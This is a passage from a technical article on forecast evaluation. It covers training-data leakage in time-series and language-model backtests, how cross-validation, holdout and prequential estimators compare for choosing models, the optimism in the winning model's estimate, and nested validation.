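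The gauges in the training data were slightly harder to forecast, even for five models that had apparently not been trained on them. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues conclude that training on a gauge's record lowered the loss by at most 5.2%, or 5.7% if nearby gauges count as related. The study could have reliably detected only an effect of 11.5% or more.

They then added copies of rainfall records to the training data of six models and continued the training. An advantage became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, whereas the original training of Chronos probably covered each day of a record about once. The copies made up 19% of the added data, which should make memorising easier than in normal training. The small version of Moirai showed no effect after 320 exposures. This fits the retraining experiment, in which the small version gained little.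 Yang and colleagues couldn't train the large version stably.

Related series can leak information even if the developer never used the test series. In an experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe, a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid in 2024 without having trained on that series. Its average error was 43% lower when its training data included bus, road and train ridership from the same months.

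Meyer and colleagues tested a weaker case with the S&P 500 share index in 2020. They trained two versions of a small network on 484 series, one with data ending before the pandemic and the other with data ending after the crash. The series included seven other share indices, one of them also American. Up to the start of May, the version with later data had a 12% lower average error and did better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two versions were equally accurate. Any global model can have this problem if the series in its collection end on different dates.

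Language models pose the same problem when researchers test them on past events. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a family of language models, each trained only on text up to a certain year. It compares trading signals that such models derived from news headlines with signals from versions also trained on later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, from 3.20 to 3.65. For two other sets of models, the ratio rose from 3.37 to 3.52 and from 0.86 to 1.46.

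Even partial knowledge of an outcome can lower the loss a lot. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 60% without knowing the outcome, and the event happens. Its squared error is 0.16. If partial recall of the news moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80%, the squared error falls by 75%, to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that, in general, leakage that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error.

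The usual check for this kind of leakage compares a model's loss on events before and after the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading language models only on questions resolved after that date, and four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, probably because training data are more informative about the period just after they end than about later periods.

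They propose looking for a jump in the loss at the date itself, since knowledge gained without leakage should fade gradually. This way, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual comparison.

Drift can also hide leakage. In the rainfall study, the loss on records from after the release of Chronos was about 8% lower than on records from 2010 to 2014 from the same group of gauges, because the rainfall had become easier to forecast. Comparing the two periods would have made it look as if the model gained nothing from its training data, whether or not it had. One remedy is to also test models that can't have seen either period. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) reports that the results of two such models changed by less than 2% between the periods before and after June 2024, so a larger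 change in another model on those data would be suspicious.

A forecaster who only wants to estimate the model's future loss doesn't need to separate these effects, and only needs to test on data from after the model's training data end, as Meyer and colleagues recommend. But if the training data end in June and the test takes place in December, a monthly series has at most six test values, and adding more series helps less if the same shocks affect all of them. A newer version of the model may have been trained on those six months too, and testing it would then require later data.

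## Whether the most accurate estimate picks the best model

Forecasters use loss estimates to predict how large a model's errors will be and to choose between models. A bakery needs to know the size of the errors to decide how much spare bread to bake, but to choose between a linear regression and a random forest, it only needs to know which has the smaller errors. An estimator can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. For models trained on many series, for example, Cerqueira and colleagues found in 2026 that splitting by time gave slightly more accurate loss estimates, while splitting by series led to better model choices when new series kept appearing.

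### Four models and two estimators

In the invented example below, estimator P is always 3 too high and estimator Q is never off by more than 0.6.

| Model | True loss | Estimate from P | Estimate from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 10.6 |
| B | 11 | 14 | 10.4 |
| C | 12 | 15 | 12.6 |
| D | 13 | 16 | 12.4 |
| Average absolute error | | 3 | 0.6 |
| Model with the lowest estimate | | A | B |

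P's errors are five times as large as Q's, but P ranks all four models correctly. Q wrongly puts B ahead of A and D ahead of C. A forecaster who relies on Q will use B, whose loss is 10% higher than the best model's. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) makes the same point with a similar chart and notes that Breiman and Spector had already found such differences for independent data.

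Any error that two models share cancels out when a forecaster compares them. If each estimate has a typical error of s, and the errors for two models have a correlation of r, the estimated gap between the models has a typical error of

s × √(2 × (1 − r))

Suppose an estimator's errors for two models each have standard deviation s, and the correlation between them is r. The error in the estimated difference between the models' losses then has standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)), which is 0.63 when s = 2 and r = 0.95, and 1 when s = 1 and r = 0.5. If one model's true loss is lower by 1 and the errors are normally distributed, the first estimator ranks the two models correctly about 94% of the time and the second about 84%, although the second estimator's error for each model has half the standard deviation.

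Much of the error in a loss estimate is shared across models. A calm test period lowers every model's loss, and a process that becomes harder to forecast usually raises it.

Leakage can bias the choice of model because it lowers the estimated loss more for flexible models. In Schnaubelt's experiment on stock returns, shuffled cross-validation under-estimated the loss by 0.39 percentage points more for the random forest than for the logistic regression, so it would have favoured the forest even if the forest had been slightly worse. With a holdout on the last 10% of the data, the difference was only 0.02 points.

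Tests on short training sets also favour simple models because, as Li points out, the loss of complex models falls more slowly as data are added. The approximate learning curve for autoregressions shows how this can reverse the choice between two models. Suppose a forecaster has 200 rows with a noise variance of 1. One model has eight lags and omits nothing important. The other has two lags, and the missing lags add 0.05 to its expected squared error.

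| Where the loss comes from | Two lags | Eight lags | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model, 200 training rows | 1.060 | 1.040 | Eight lags |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 1.061 | 1.044 | Eight lags |
| Holdout, 70/30 | 1.064 | 1.057 | Eight lags |
| Prequential, growing blocks, last six tests only | 1.067 | 1.066 | Almost a tie |
| Prequential, growing blocks, all nine tests | 1.081 | 1.126 | Two lags |
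| Prequential, sliding blocks | 1.150 | 1.400 | Two lags |

The eight-lag model is better only when trained on more than 120 rows, so a scheme that trains mostly on fewer rows will tend to choose the wrong model. On a single series of 200 rows, chance would often affect the choice more than these small gaps do. But chance doesn't favour either model, while short training sets always favour the simpler one.

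### Ten estimators and fifty models

The 2021 study by Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tested how well loss estimation methods work for choosing forecasting models on 3,111 real series. The M4 forecasting competition supplied 2,937 daily series with at least 500 observations, and the other 174 series came from the 2020 comparison of loss estimates. The candidates were 50 models from 11 families, including random forests, support vector regressions, neural networks and penalised linear regressions. All of them forecast one step ahead.

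For each series, the researchers used ten estimators to score the 50 models on the first 70% of the data, and for each estimator they picked the model with the lowest average RMSE. They then compared that model's RMSE on the last 30% with the lowest RMSE among the 50 models there. The last three columns of the table show how much higher the chosen model's RMSE was, as a percentage, in the median series.

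| Estimator | Chose the best model | All series | Under 1,000 observations | Over 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential, growing blocks | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| hv-blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% | 0.26% |
| Modified cross-validation | 7% | 0.30% | 1.33% | 0.26% |
| Prequential, growing blocks with a gap | 9% | 0.30% | 1.48% | 0.26% |
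| Shuffled cross-validation | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Prequential, sliding blocks | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% | 0.28% |
| Prequential, growing blocks, trimmed | 9% | 0.35% | 1.39% | 0.30% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

A random choice would find the best of 50 models 2% of the time. All ten estimators did better than that, but they still missed the best model on at least nine series out of ten. Choosing the wrong model usually raised the out-of-sample loss only slightly. Many candidates were near-duplicates, such as random forests with 250 and 500 trees, so several models probably came close to the best one on most series.

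The estimators rank differently here than in the 2020 comparison. Shuffled cross-validation gave some of the worst loss estimates there, but the models it picked here were almost as good as those picked by the best estimators, and it ranked second on the 371 shorter series. Repeated holdout gave the closest estimates for non-stationary series in 2020 but ranked second to last here. Apart from the single holdout, all the estimators were within 0.07 percentage points of each other. Cerqueira and colleagues concluded that the choice among them makes no significant difference to model selection, and that forecasters should avoid the single holdout unless they have a lot of data.

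Every estimator chose a much worse model than the best one on some series, which the medians don't show. The middle half of the series spans 0.68 points for blocked cross-validation and 1.64 points for the single holdout. The study didn't separate stationary from non-stationary series, so it doesn't show whether drift changes the ranking. Daily M4 series make up 94% of the collection, so the results may not apply to other data, such as monthly sales.

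Some of the measured loss from model selection is unavoidable, because the model that does best on the hidden rows is partly lucky. Suppose all 50 models are equally good, there are 1,000 hidden rows, and the models' measured losses have a correlation of 0.99. Each RMSE then varies by about 2.2% by chance, and the lowest of the 50 will be about 0.5% below the average. Any estimator's choice would seem about 0.5% worse than the best, although no better choice was possible. The differences between estimators are therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

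The study also tried voting cross-validation, which ranks the models on each fold and averages the ranks instead of the losses. Suppose model A has losses of 5, 5 and 20 on three folds, and model B has losses of 6, 6 and 15. B has the lower average loss, 9 against 10, but A has the better average rank because its loss is lower on two of the three folds. Across all the series, voting slightly improved the choices of blocked cross-validation, from 0.29% to 0.28%, and worsened those of shuffled cross-validation, from 0.32% to 0.35%.

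Cerqueira and colleagues highlight how well the trimmed prequential scheme did on shorter series compared with the untrimmed one. It did better only when they averaged ranks, at 1.30% against 1.44%. When they averaged errors, both schemes were at 1.39%. The learning-curve argument for dropping the earliest tests is sound, but this study offers only weak evidence that dropping them leads to better model choices.

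### Choosing settings for macroeconomic forecasts

Economic data are a harder test for cross-validation because the series are short and the economy changes. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) forecast five US monthly variables from 1980 to 2017, 1 to 24 months ahead: industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates.

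Every two years, they chose each model's settings again using only the data available by then. They compared five-fold cross-validation with forward validation on the last 25% of those data. For linear models they also tried two information criteria, AIC and BIC, which need no test data. Both add a penalty for each parameter to the model's training error, and BIC's penalty is usually larger.

The table shows how the choice of method changed the share of variance that the linear models' forecasts explained, in percentage points relative to BIC.

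| Method for choosing settings | Models using only the variable's own past | Models also using many other indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | +0.24 | −0.31 |
| AIC | −0.37 | −0.65 |
| Forward validation on the last 25% | −1.26 | −1.44 |

Only forward validation differed from BIC at the 5% level. When Goulet Coulombe and colleagues added nonlinear and penalised models, cross-validation was still at least as good as forward validation on average for almost all variables and horizons. These effects are small compared with the effect of model type, since nonlinear methods raised the explained share by up to 23 percentage points.

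Most of forward validation's disadvantage came from recessions. In linear models that used only the variable's own past, cross-validation led by 1.3 points outside recessions and 3.1 points during them. In the other linear models, it led by 0.6 points outside recessions and 5.1 points during them. Small models did better in expansions and large ones in recessions, so settings that suited the last few years of growth could fail when a downturn began. Cross-validation averages over the whole history, including earlier recessions, and its choices changed more slowly. The test period included only five US recessions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

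The study also shows that model selection can tolerate some leakage. For most of the variables, the target at the 12-month horizon is the average change over those 12 months, so the targets of neighbouring rows share 11 months. This overlap should make cross-validation's loss estimates too low, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues expected cross-validation to choose badly if the models' errors were correlated. It mostly chose well, probably because the overlap lowered the estimates of competing settings by similar amounts. In models with many indicators, the exceptions were housing starts and the 24-month horizon, where the overlap is longest. In models without them, the exception was inflation.

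### Why the winner's estimate is too low

A forecaster who picks the model with the lowest estimated loss usually wants to report that estimate too, but it is too low on average even if each model's estimate is unbiased. Suppose 100 models all have a true loss of 10, and each estimate differs from 10 by chance with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate is typically around 7.5, so the forecaster expects a loss of 7.5 from the chosen model, but its later loss will average 10.

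Li gives an approximate upper limit for this gap. If each estimate has a standard deviation of s, the best of N candidates looks better than it is by up to about

s × √(2 × ln N)

For N = 100, ln N is 4.6, so the limit is about 3 standard deviations. The next table compares the limit with the average gap for independent, normally distributed estimates of equally good models.

| Candidates | Upper limit, in standard deviations | Average gap |
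|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, so going from 100 to 1,000 models adds less than going from two to ten. The standard deviation matters more. With the holdout's 18% standard error in the earlier 200-row example, the best of 100 independent candidates would look about 45% better than it is. With ten-fold cross-validation's 10% standard error, the gap would be about 25%.

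Real candidates aren't independent, because they forecast the same rows and make similar mistakes. If the chance errors of any two candidates have correlation r, the average gap is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.9, it falls to about 14% for the holdout and 8% for cross-validation. It shrinks further if some candidates are clearly worse than others, since those are unlikely to be picked. This explains why the RMSE estimates in Bergmeir and Benítez's 2012 comparison were only slightly too low, even though it reported the lowest loss from up to 20 settings.

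Choosing the model with the lowest estimate also magnifies the bias from leakage, because that model tends to be the one that benefits most from the leak. Suppose model A has a true loss of 10 and leakage lowers its estimate to 9.5, while model B has a true loss of 10.5 and leakage lowers its estimate to 9. Leakage lowers the two estimates by 1 on average, but the forecaster chooses B and under-estimates its loss by 1.5. This error doesn't shrink as the test set grows.

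These problems are severe in finance, where firms try many trading strategies on the same price history. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017) argues that a holdout tends to be unreliable for these backtests, and proposes a form of cross-validation that estimates the probability that a selection process has overfitted the past. An investor who checks 100 strategies against a holdout and keeps the best has made the holdout part of the selection, so it no longer provides an independent test.

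Li cites 2015 work by Dwork and others showing that people can safely reuse a holdout if they see its results only through a differentially private mechanism, which adds random noise to each answer. The optimism then depends on how much information they extract from the holdout, not just on how many models they try.

### Nested validation

Nested validation separates the choice of the model from the estimate of its loss. With 100 rows, a forecaster could proceed as follows:

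1. Set aside rows 81 to 100.
2. Compare all the candidates on rows 1 to 80, for example by blocked cross-validation, and choose the one with the lowest estimate.
3. Refit the chosen model on rows 1 to 80 and measure its loss once on rows 81 to 100.
4. Report that loss, then repeat the selection on all 100 rows to get the model for actual use.

The loss in step 3 is free of the winner's optimism because rows 81 to 100 played no part in the choice. Li recommends always placing the outer test after the data used for selection, even if the inner comparison uses purged cross-validation. Leakage in the inner comparison can still lead to a worse choice, but the outer test will include the resulting increase in loss.

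On a short series, this protection makes the estimate noisier. If the forecaster chose among 100 equally good candidates by ten-fold cross-validation on all 100 rows, the estimate would have a chance error of about 14% for squared error. With a correlation of 0.9 between candidates, it would also be about 11% too low on average. The nested estimate removes this bias but uses only 20 test rows, so its chance error is about 32%. On any one series, it will usually be further from the truth than the biased estimate.

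With 10,000 rows, the same calculation gives a chance error of 1.4% and a bias of 1.1% without nesting, and a chance error of 3.2% with nesting. The nested estimate is still noisier, but the noise is now small enough for most purposes. Nesting has a greater advantage when the candidates' errors are less alike or when leakage increases the bias.

More outer tests reduce the noise. For example, the forecaster could repeat the selection after rows 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and test each winner on the next ten rows. This gives 50 test rows and cuts the chance error to 20%. But a different model may win each time, so the average describes the selection procedure rather than any one model. With 100 candidates and ten inner folds, repeating the selection also takes about 5,000 fits, compared with 1,000 for ordinary cross-validation.

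The first of these selections has only 50 rows. If the forecaster also uses forward validation for the inner comparison and starts testing halfway through, the smallest training set has 25 rows, a quarter of the series. Li's limit on forward validation, that the smallest training share plus the tested share can't exceed 1, then applies to both the outer and the inner tests.

Such small training sets can change which model a method selects. In the earlier example with 200 rows, the trimmed prequential scheme rated the two-lag and eight-lag models almost equally. If the forecaster sets aside the last 40 rows for an outer test, the scheme has only 160 rows to work with. It then scores the two-lag model at 1.071 and the eight-lag model at 1.083, so it tends to choose the two-lag model, which is worse. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 144 of the 160 rows and still favours the eight-lag model.

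A forecaster who only wants to choose a model doesn't need the outer test, because underestimating the winner's loss doesn't change which model has the lowest estimate. A forecaster who also needs to estimate the loss can reduce this bias without nesting by testing fewer models. Cutting the list from 100 models to ten reduces the average gap between the winner's estimated and true loss from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.5, and leaves every row available for comparing models.
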